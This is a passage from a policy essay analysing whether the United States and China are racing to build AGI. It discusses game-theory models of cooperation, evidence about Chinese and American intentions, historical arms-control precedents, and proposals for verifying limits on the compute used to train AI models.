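The earlier example with a cost of 10 is a prisoner's dilemma if the countries play once. Suppose they play repeatedly, and a country earns 3 in each round while both are careful, 2 while both accelerate, and 4 when it accelerates alone. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the study's formulas give a value of 87 for keeping the agreement and about 71 for breaking it. A country that cheats has only a small chance of winning before its rival retaliates, and then faces years of lower returns and a more dangerous AGI at the end. If the chance is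 80% per round, keeping the agreement is worth about 61 and breaking it about 64, so cheating is the better choice.

An agreement is therefore easiest to keep while AGI is remote and hardest when it is close. Companies could make more money when both countries race, since faster development may bring better products to market sooner. If they made, say, 3 a round from racing against 2 from caution, a country would gain by cheating even at a 10% chance of AGI. The study also keeps the chance of AGI constant. If it rose every year, a country that expected the agreement to collapse as AGI got close might leave early.

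*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, starts from a game played once between the United States and China, in which cooperation brings the most growth but each side's best policy is to sabotage the other. Root finds that repeated play makes the competition worse, as do "wonder weapons" produced by AGI breakthroughs and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Accumulating danger, for example from misuse or the spread of the technology, can make cooperation possible in the model.

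### What price do states put on catastrophe?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask how bad a catastrophe would have to be for self-interested states to prefer a moratorium on superintelligence. Their paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it.

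In the paper's model, each of two states either pauses or races, and a racer that wins has a 15% risk of causing a catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, and the harm of a catastrophe is measured on the same scale. In the harshest version, a state gets nothing if its rival wins safely. According to the paper's formulas, two equally capable states will then both race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a stag hunt, where each does best by matching the other's choice. Above 8.9 each will pause whatever the other does. If the loser still gets 0.3 from the winner's technology, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

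When one state is far ahead, a fourth outcome, called "subversion", is possible, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. The leader expects to win anyway and has little reason to take risks, while the laggard sees cutting corners as its only chance. This gives some support to the fear that a rival would exploit American restraint, although the leader in this case is still right to hold back.

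A threshold of 1.6 is low if catastrophe means human extinction, so on these assumptions a prisoner's dilemma is hard to sustain. But Roussel and colleagues take the 15% from surveys of AI researchers, whereas the beliefs that matter are those of political leaders. As evidence that concern is growing, they cite polls, an open letter with more than 30,000 signatures and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. But a government gives up very little by signing a declaration. Rendall and colleagues quote a more recent statement by President Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

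When both states "pause" in this model, they still develop superintelligence, but with complete safety, and one of them wins. The model therefore compares a reckless race with a perfectly safe one. It does not show that states would agree to give up superintelligence for good, which a state that expected to win would find harder to accept.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a much bleaker conclusion because it gives states different aims. It defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Alignment work slows the growth of capability, so each state cuts it to the minimum. The paper justifies this measure of security by arguing that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and misalignment a future one. But the prisoner's dilemma arises because the measure has no term for catastrophe. A state that followed it would race even if it was sure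 that disaster lay ahead.

States or companies can still race even when a model includes the risk of catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses real-options theory, a method for deciding when to invest under uncertainty. In its model, the faster firms deploy AGI, the greater the risk of ruin for everyone. The paper identifies a "suicide region", in which competition drives firms to invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by doing so. They do this because a firm that waits gives up its chance of winning and is still exposed to a disaster caused by its rival. Verification slows this race during development but makes the final stage less stable, which fits the RAND finding that restraint is most fragile when AGI is near.

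### Different games need different institutions

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, consider who would have to enforce restraint. In a coordination problem, such as settling on common technical standards, professional bodies and shared norms can do much of the enforcing, because nobody gains by departing from a standard that everyone else uses. In a prisoner's dilemma, strong states or international bodies have to reward compliance and punish cheating. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect advanced AI to create mostly prisoner's dilemmas, because civilian advances will quickly find military uses.

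A stag hunt over AGI falls in between. No state wants to cheat a partner it trusts, but a norm may not be enough to create that trust when a mistake could be fatal.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think four arrangements might work for states' military AI. States could stop the technology from spreading and agree on norms for its use, accept intrusive monitoring of development everywhere, or hand the most advanced work to a single international body. Or one power could dominate. They think it is too early to say which of the cooperative arrangements is most feasible, and they find no clear case of major powers limiting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

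They also suggest that governments will accept stricter limits while they are unsure who would win. A state that might lose has reason to want protection for losers, but it may want fewer rules once it is confident of winning. Companies' current lead over governments in AI may also help, because states can fine companies and hold them to laws in ways they cannot do to each other. This advantage could disappear if governments built their own AGI projects.

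### What the models cannot show

Most of these models treat a state as one person with one set of aims. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American government has an election to win every four years, which can make a short-term gain more attractive than the country's long-term interest. The models also give states very few choices. A real government could steal its rival's work, slow down for six months or spend more on safety while continuing to build.

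The RAND model also assumes that both countries see the same risks. In the opening example, one government might instead believe the high estimates of danger, 40% and 50%, while the other believes the low ones, 10% and 20%. The confident government will race whatever the other does. If the worried government understands this, it will race too, because it values racing at 1.0 and holding back at 0.6. One confident government is enough to start a race that the other would have preferred to avoid. This is a better argument for the inevitability claim than a prisoner's dilemma between two governments that agree about the danger, but it depends on what each government believes.

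Mathematical models cannot supply those beliefs. In a stag hunt, game theory does not predict which of the two equilibria the states will reach. American officials can use a model to work out how to respond to a China that is determined to race, or to one that would hold back if the United States did, but they need evidence from China to know which they face. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

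## Is China racing the United States to AGI?

China wants to lead the world in AI by 2030, and its armed forces are adopting the technology quickly. There is much less public evidence that its government is trying to build AGI before the United States does. American officials talk about a race far more openly, but they, too, often mean something broader than AGI.

### What would count as evidence

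A government racing to AGI would probably do most of six things: name AGI as an aim and try to reach it first, spend public money specifically on AGI, keep the work secret, control what its researchers publish and where they travel, put the leading laboratories under military direction, and speed up when its rival pulls ahead.

No single sign is conclusive. Companies keep secrets from their competitors, and armies buy a lot of AI that has nothing to do with AGI. The Manhattan Project would have shown every sign except the first, because the US government did not announce it until the bomb was ready. So China's official silence about AGI would mean little if the other signs pointed to a secret programme.

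### Declared aims

American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, when China's State Council published its plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. China's current national strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. It mainly aims to spread AI through industry, to boost the economy and ease the country's demographic problems. The five-year plan of March 2026 does mention general AI, but says only that China will "explore" its "development paths". China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds more like a tool with many uses than a turning point in history.

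The Trump administration called its 2025 action plan "Winning the AI Race", and Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* describes it as treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner. Yet several of the president's advisers do not think AGI is close. Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI, called the idea that AGI is imminent "a distraction". David Sacks, then the White House "AI czar", defined victory as a world that runs on American technology rather than China's. The Biden administration came closer to racing for AGI. Some of its senior members thought that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly and give its first owner lasting dominance, and they tried to slow China down by cutting off its supply of chips.

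### Money and computing power

If Beijing wanted AGI quickly, it would probably gather its scarce advanced chips in a few very large data centres, but Transformer reports no concerted move to do so. Chinese companies also have much less to spend. Zhipu AI, which openly pursues AGI, had raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines, partly because of government policy and partly because of their constraints.

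The shortage of chips makes this low spending hard to interpret. Mahmood (2026), who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, told a House committee that China intends to overtake the United States by 2030 but that its "ambitions outstrip its abilities", because it is weak in capital, talent and semiconductors. The sceptics disagree with him about whether China is trying at all. But a country that is short of chips has more reason to pool the ones it has, so if Beijing has not done so, that supports the sceptics.

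US federal spending does not clearly point to an AGI race either. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but the government has cut research budgets. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, expects the intelligence agencies' warnings about AI to put pressure on the government to review those cuts. Most of the money for frontier AI comes from private companies, and CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* points out that the leading ones are pursuing profit and are not building weapons.

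### Secrecy and control of researchers

Rendall and colleagues see nothing yet like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Many Chinese companies even release open models, which users can customise. A government would be unlikely to allow this if it believed that a lead of a few months could decide who dominated the world.

There are some signs that China is tightening control over AI. Early in 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China also runs models that are not available to the public. China evidently regards AI as strategically important, but it would have the same reasons to protect valuable industrial secrets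 even if nobody in its government had thought about AGI.

### Military direction

What China's armed forces buy is better evidence that Beijing sees AI as a source of military power. Under its policy of military-civil fusion, China puts civilian technology and companies at the service of the armed forces. The *2025 Annual Report* of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) quotes researchers who say their data leave "little doubt" that this fusion is now a reality. The Cipher Brief adds that China is deploying autonomous drones quickly and making drone swarms part of its military doctrine.

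Military-civil fusion would make it easier for the Chinese army to take over an AGI that a private company had built. Other countries therefore have good reason to worry about Chinese companies, but the policy does not show that the army has ordered any of them to build AGI. For example, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies found that DeepSeek was involved in the army's efforts to modernise military healthcare, which does not require AGI.

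The Pentagon also buys from frontier developers but has had trouble directing them. It gave Anthropic a $200 million contract in July 2025. Talks later broke down because the company would not waive its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

### Reactions to the rival

The two governments react to each other, especially over chips. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American controls and Chinese countermeasures reinforce each other. According to Phenomenal World (2025), Biden's limits on chip exports may well have encouraged innovation in China rather than slowing it.

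American officials respond to Chinese progress too. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Sacks said it proved Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order on AI. A year later Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, signed a strategy which stated that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of moving imperfectly. This mutual response comes closer to an arms race than anything else in the record, but the two sides are competing over chips and the military use of existing AI, and either could do so without aiming at AGI.

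### Did Americans invent the race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026) that the story of a China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", a conclusion quoted by Rendall and colleagues. *When the Chips Are Down*, which he wrote with Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim in April 2026, traces how American technology companies spread the story. One of the co-authors gives an early example in the Transformer article. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Sceptics see the contest to build AGI as mainly one among American companies, which vastly outspend their Chinese competitors.

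*Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews earlier literature and reaches a compatible finding. It argues that the Cold War comparison has spread largely because officials and commentators came to treat AI as a matter of national security.

The claim that China is racing could be true even if it serves the people who make it. The sceptics' case therefore rests on China's plans and spending, and there is some evidence against it. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025). The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu have stated similar ambitions. Transformer replies that Chinese experts often mean something different by AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and the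 computer scientist Andrew Yao both argue that a true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. This is a weak reply, because a country that pursued AGI through robots would still be pursuing AGI. A better reply is that these are the aims of companies and scientists, and the government has not adopted them.

US intelligence agencies are more worried than the sceptics. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) reports that their annual threat assessment calls China "the most capable competitor" in AI. They also think Beijing has a coordinated national strategy to displace the United States as the leading AI power by 2030. Their view deserves weight because they can see secret evidence that academics cannot. But AI leadership by 2030 is a broad goal that China announced in 2017, and a country could achieve it through factories, exports and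 drones rather than AGI. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) also describes the assessment as focused mainly on threats over the next year, so it is unlikely to settle a question about AGI.

Ó hÉigeartaigh doubts that China intends to race the United States to AGI, but he thinks it plausible that AI could one day allow the leading country to keep its advantage indefinitely. If Chinese leaders came to believe this and acted on it, his evidence about their present aims would quickly be out of date.

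### How far behind are China's models?

Recent estimates put the best Chinese models three to seven months behind the best American ones. The Cipher Brief gives a gap of three to six months, which DeepSeek itself acknowledged when it released its V4 model, and also cites an estimate of about seven months from the research group Epoch AI. In August 2026, American experts put the gap at about six months or less, according to Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, citing a New York Times report.

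The estimates differ partly because no comparison covers every model and every test. The estimate of three to six months compares open Chinese models with closed American ones and leaves out unreleased models from either side. Perez thinks the true gap could be larger or smaller than the public figures suggest. A model may also come close to the leader on some tests and trail badly on others, so the result depends on which tests the analyst picks.

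The same American experts think China is several years behind in making the advanced chips that train and run these models, a much larger gap than in the models themselves. This is partly because knowledge about AI spreads more easily than the ability to manufacture chips. Lawfare describes AI knowledge as "leaky" because rivals can copy it or distil it, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. It is therefore risky to infer from a six-month gap in models that China is about to take the lead, since a company that learns by copying the leader can stay close behind for years without being able to overtake.

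How much a gap matters also depends on how fast the technology is moving. If progress doubled in speed, a country that stayed six months behind would be twice as far behind in capability. People who expect an intelligence explosion can therefore regard a small lead as decisive, while others think the same lead leaves the two countries nearly level.

### Why would Washington sell China its chips?

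In December 2025 President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this and earlier relaxations of the export controls as signs that the US government has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. America's lead in AI is largest in chips, and a government that thought China might soon build AGI and use it to dominate the world would be very reluctant to sell them.

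Sacks argued for selling the chips, saying it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for the United States to give China a reason to develop its own. This makes sense if the race is a long one for market share, because dependence on American suppliers could give Washington influence over China for decades. But if AGI is two years away and its first owner will rule the world, the chips would help China at once and most of the influence would come too late. So the H200 decision suggests that the people who made it either did not expect AGI soon or did not think it would be decisive.

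This is not the settled belief of the whole government. The administration has repeatedly changed its position on chip sales, and Chris McGuire, who worked on the subject under Biden, calls its policy "incoherent". John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, has said that comparing AI to "digital nuclear weapons" is not misplaced.

Beijing has not bought every chip it could get. In 2025 it summoned Nvidia to answer claims about the security of its chips, which the company denied. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) expected China to ban the chips from government and defence purchasing and push harder for self-sufficiency. A government desperate to reach AGI first would be reluctant to refuse the best chips available, but one preparing for a long rivalry might well accept a delay now so that the United States could not cut off its supply later.

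### An arms race or a race to adopt?

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, has long objected to the term "arms race". He begins his article *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) by denying that an AI arms race exists. But he saw dangers in military competition over AI, including faster wars, weaker human control and armies that cut corners on testing because they believed they were in a race.

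Scharre explained his objection to the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025. He said that an arms race in the scholarly sense would push defence spending above normal levels, as the competition over battleships did in the early twentieth century. A Bloomberg analysis from a couple of years earlier had put AI at about 1% of the US defence budget. "That's not even a priority," Scharre said, suggesting that the Pentagon's real priority was the Joint Strike Fighter.

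Scharre thinks the two countries' armed forces are competing to adopt AI. If American companies are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, but the US military takes five to ten years to put new AI to use, then a military that halved this delay would gain far more than one whose suppliers stayed a few months ahead. He thinks it is unclear which side has the advantage, because the outcome will depend on how well each military experiments and reorganises.

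The 1% figure is less persuasive than the argument about adoption. It is several years old, and a small part of a budget can grow unusually fast. The Pentagon's $13.4 billion request for autonomy and AI in fiscal year 2026 was more than seven times its AI request for 2024. The two requests cover different things, so the real increase may be smaller, but it could still be well above normal. The 1% figure is also weak evidence about AGI, since private companies pay for most of that work.

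The argument about adoption has exceptions. Scharre himself expects armed forces to adopt AI fastest in cyber operations, where the work is done on computers. According to Hindustan Times, the National Security Agency is already testing Mythos, an Anthropic system that finds weaknesses in software, for both attack and defence. A six-month lead in cyber operations could matter a great deal. An AGI might also speed up adoption elsewhere by doing much of the planning, programming and training that slows it down.

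### Russia and other states

Russia does not appear to be a serious contender for AGI. UTS places only the United States and China in the top tier, with strength in infrastructure, research and commercial use. Putin's remark about AI and ruling the world shows that he values the technology, but Russia would need far more than his interest to build AGI.

Other governments have smaller ambitions or budgets. The European Union and India are investing in AI, but on a much smaller scale than the United States and China, according to Modern Diplomacy's *AI Sovereignty and the New Cold War*. The Middle East Institute reports that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are each building their own AI industry to gain an advantage in their region. A 2020 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, but most of them probably could not afford the chips now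 required to train a frontier model. Cheaper methods could make some of them competitive again.

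## Have states held back from weapons before, and could they do so with AGI?

States have limited or given up many weapons, but mostly ones they could do without or could monitor in each other's arsenals. AGI might be more valuable than any of them, and inspectors have never had to look for it. If the United States and China are not yet racing to build AGI, they still have time to agree not to. Five episodes from the twentieth century help show whether such an agreement could last.

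### Two races against weaker rivals than expected

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom, and scientists who had fled Hitler feared that Germany would soon have a bomb. The fear was reasonable, because Germany had excellent physicists and a supply of uranium. But in June 1942 the physicist Werner Heisenberg briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister, who concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. Germany kept a modest research programme that never got a reactor working. That same summer the US Army took over the American effort, which grew to employ more than 100,000 people.

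American intelligence officers did not find proof that Germany was far behind in building an atomic bomb until November 1944, when they found papers that a German physicist had left in Strasbourg. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project soon afterwards, but the work continued. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and in August the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, which had never come close to building one.

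Supporters of racing can fairly say that fear of a rival was enough to start the race for the atomic bomb. But Germany's decision not to make a full-scale attempt counts against the idea that technology has an unstoppable momentum. Germany was a great power fighting for its survival, and it knew that a bomb was possible in principle. It held back because of the cost and the delay, not on moral grounds, but governments may judge AGI by cost and delay too.

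Secrecy also helped bring the Soviet Union into the race. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

The United States overestimated a rival again in the "missile gap". After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American intelligence analysts thought the Soviets might have up to 500 intercontinental missiles within about four years. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961, using photographs from the new Corona spy satellites, the analysts cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Historians now think there were about four.

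Better information corrected the estimate but did not stop the buildup. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and by then the air force, the manufacturers and many members of Congress had a stake in the programme. The Soviet Union, which had been behind, built more missiles in response and overtook the American total around 1970. If American officials are wrong about China's plans for AGI, it would be better for them to find out before they have built an agency and an industry in response.

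### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for the international control of atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, from uranium mining to enrichment. It would inspect all countries and punish violators, and no great power could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union proposed banning the weapons first and introducing controls later.

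The two sides disputed the order of the steps because each proposal would have left the other side exposed in the meantime. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its project while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have lost its advantage before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing. Neither government behaved as if it expected an agreement. Stalin had ordered a crash programme the previous August, and the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll within six weeks of Baruch's speech.

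Historians disagree about whether Stalin would have accepted any plan, so a better one might have failed too. Still, the episode suggests that states should negotiate before one of them is clearly ahead. Aschenbrenner proposes that a victorious United States offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits. This would face the same difficulty as Baruch's plan, but in a worse form, because China would have to accept permanent inferiority, whereas the Soviet Union could expect the Americans to disarm eventually.

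### A broken ban and one that held

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union. His advisers thought germs were a poor weapon for a country with nuclear bombs because they acted slowly, depended on the wind and might infect the attacker's own troops. The United States also did not want to show poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a large scale. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned states from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons but did not provide for inspectors.

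The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation, and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior manager at Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating as well.

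The Soviet Union broke the ban on biological weapons on a large scale for nearly twenty years, and the other parties could not prove it. No other case gives as much support to the argument that distrust makes agreements worthless. Yet the United States did not rebuild its own biological arsenal, even though it suspected a violation after the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk. States therefore do not always have to match a rival's weapons. The United States could hold back because its nuclear weapons already deterred a Soviet attack.

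The ban on blinding lasers has a better record. In the early 1990s several countries were developing lasers to blind soldiers, and a Chinese company was offering one for export. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and human rights groups campaigned against them. In 1995 states agreed to ban lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, before any army had used them widely. This ban has no inspectors either, but it has held, largely because armies gave up little. They kept their lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs, and they already had many other ways to disable an enemy soldier.

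### When restraint lasts

Military value explains much of this record. States gave up weapons they could readily replace, as Emery-Xu and colleagues' findings would suggest. They had nuclear weapons to use in place of biological weapons, and bullets in place of laser weapons.

States have also limited weapons that they valued highly, provided they could check on each other. In the 1963 test ban, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but continued them underground. They could detect the banned tests from abroad, but a ban on underground tests would have needed inspections, and they had failed to agree on how many. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. For 13 years American inspectors watched the gates of a missile factory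 at Votkinsk to make sure no banned missiles came out. Both countries still kept thousands of other nuclear weapons.

Restraint is also easier when few states or companies can make the weapon or its main ingredient. Only a handful of countries could build intermediate-range missiles in 1987, so an agreement between two of them was enough. Restraint is harder with biological weapons because thousands of laboratories can grow dangerous bacteria.

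The known cases are a biased sample, because weapons that nobody built leave few records. If a government rejects a proposal early, historians will find no factory and perhaps not even a file. This makes technology look harder to stop than it is. But the list of successful bans can also mislead, because armies hardly wanted many of the banned weapons. A historian writing in 1985 might also have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, because Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, was still secret.

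### How AGI compares

AGI's military value would make it hard to give up. A system that could plan campaigns, write software and design weapons would be worth far more to an army than a blinding laser. But a government that gave up AGI might be able to substitute drones, software for finding targets and narrow AI systems for cyber defence. And if leaders came to believe that they might lose control of AGI, they could see it as a weapon that might harm its owner, as Nixon's advisers saw germ weapons.

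Few companies can make the necessary chips. Most of the best AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. But China is trying to stop relying on foreign chips. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips while China built up its own industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. If China succeeds, an agreement that relies on control of foreign chips will be much weaker.

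Experts disagree most about whether anyone could verify compliance with an agreement. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two contributors to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are often identical and it runs through the whole economy. Inspectors who looked closely enough to catch a violation would also see military plans and trade secrets. Nuclear technology is easier to inspect because it occupies a small part of the economy and needs facilities that others can observe.

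Katzke and Futerman apply almost the same test and reach the opposite conclusion about superintelligence, which they expect to be distinct from ordinary AI work. They say verification has succeeded in such conditions before. The two views are compatible if an agreement covers only the largest training projects, much as the 1963 treaty covered only the nuclear tests that others could detect. Inspectors would have to find out whether anyone was training a model above an agreed size, not whether a hospital's software could also serve an army.

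### How inspectors could check a limit on training

Training takes an enormous number of arithmetical operations, so the size of a training project can be measured. An agreement could, for example, cap training at 10²⁶ operations, the figure the Biden administration used in 2023 to decide which models companies had to report. Some developers have already passed that figure, so it is only an illustration.

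An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best and perhaps 40% of that in practice. To reach the ceiling, a developer would need

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or about 2.9 million days of work by one chip. With 30,000 chips this would take about 97 days, and with 1,000 chips about eight years. The larger site would draw some 40 megawatts of electricity, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes.

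Inspectors could start by tracking advanced chips. Manufacturers would report every chip they made and who bought it, and buyers would have to show where the chips were. Inspectors could then visit the declared sites and count the chips. Satellites and electricity records could reveal undeclared data centres, because large sites need power lines and cooling equipment.

Counting chips does not show what they are being used for, since a data centre answering customers' questions looks much like one training a new model. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, proposed that each chip should record a kind of fingerprint of the model it was working on from time to time. The developer would keep a full record of the training, and inspectors would rerun short stretches of it to see whether the fingerprints matched. They could do this at a site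 that both sides trusted, so that the model never left it. Manufacturers would have to build this function into their chips, and millions of chips already in use do not have it.

Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI could help states monitor arms control agreements and even make binding promises. AGI would arrive too late to police an agreement against building it, but less capable AI systems could already search satellite images and shipping records.

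### What would defeat the checks

A country that hid 3,000 chips from the inspectors, a tenth of the number in the example, would need about two years and eight months to reach the ceiling. That would give the other side a long time to discover the project and respond, so a small amount of cheating would not ruin the agreement at first.

More efficient algorithms would gradually change this. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard had been halving about every eight months. If that continued for three years, the same 3,000 chips could produce an equally capable model in about six weeks. The parties would have to keep lowering the ceiling, and inspectors would have to visit smaller and smaller sites. Eventually these would include universities and ordinary companies, and Vaynman and Volpe's objection would apply in full.

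A state could also spread its training over several small sites or rent chips abroad. US officials already worry about renting. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), the US Commerce Department issued rules on 16 November restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. An inspector would need to know who was using each data centre as well as who owned it.

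Theft is harder to guard against, because someone who steals a finished model does not have to train one. A developer can also improve a model after its main training, or let it work longer on each problem, without breaking a limit on training. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI cannot be counted the way planes or missiles can, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong.

Verification can still be useful despite these weaknesses. An agreement needs to give each side enough warning to respond. Limits on chips could probably provide that warning for some years, but providing it indefinitely would require much more intrusive inspection.

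### Proposals for international control

A moratorium would be the simplest agreement to describe. States would stop training systems above a certain size for a fixed period or until they knew how to control them. Some American politicians want to go further. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, calls on Congress in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

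A moratorium would preserve the leader's advantage, so the country in second place has reason to distrust it, while the leader has reason to fear that its rival would use the time to catch up in secret. Chips and algorithms would also keep improving, so when the pause ended, developers might advance faster than anyone could test the results. In her chapter of the RAND collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period may be a long stretch before AGI in which states cannot tell what their rivals have, and a moratorium could lengthen it. Her objection is strong against a pause that relies on promises, but much weaker against one with inspections, which would reduce the uncertainty she fears.

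A joint international project would replace rival efforts. Katzke and Futerman cite a 2023 proposal by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis for a Multinational AGI Consortium. Members would pool their money and scientists, and no government would have to wonder what the others were building in secret. This might appeal to states that do not expect to win a race.

It is also the closest proposal to the Baruch Plan and shares most of its problems. Private and national projects would have to stop, and the world would still need inspectors to check that they had. The country that hosted the project might seize it in a crisis. Scientists could take what they had learned home and start again. If the project succeeded, whoever ran it would have the power that states had feared a rival would gain. And if AGI is too dangerous to build, a shared project would still be dangerous, even though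 it would remove the pressure to hurry.

Vaynman and Volpe propose a less ambitious "AI cartel", in which leading states and companies would make military AI recognisable, for example with verifiable watermarks or separate hardware. Companies might join because governments would pay more for approved systems and shut others out of profitable markets. A government that saw a rival build a large data centre could then check whether its purpose was commercial or military, instead of assuming the worst.

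The proposed cartel would suit drones and targeting systems better than AGI. The Pentagon already gives its staff commercial models through GenAI.mil, so it would have to separate systems that it has spent years bringing together. A watermark would show only a system's current purpose, and an army could put a civilian AGI to military use overnight. The cartel would not stop anyone from building AGI. At best it would make states less suspicious of each other while they built it, and the leading companies might use its standards to keep out competitors.

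### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI but, as far as their public statements show, not limits on AGI. Their officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Czech Centrum.cz article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* describes this agreement as a forerunner of the 2026 talks. Like the ban on blinding lasers, the agreement did not require either side to give up something it badly wanted. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would respect such a rule. They point to the Soviet "dead hand", a precedent for automating launch decisions, and suggest that a weaker state that was losing ground might want a similar system.

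The talks in 2026 have covered more subjects. In September, the US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI as part of their trade negotiations, led by Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely except that the White House writes "SI" where China's State Council writes "AI".

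UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had confirmed their next exchange for November 27, but it is unclear whether it went ahead. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The incident channel still had no public rules in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that official statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

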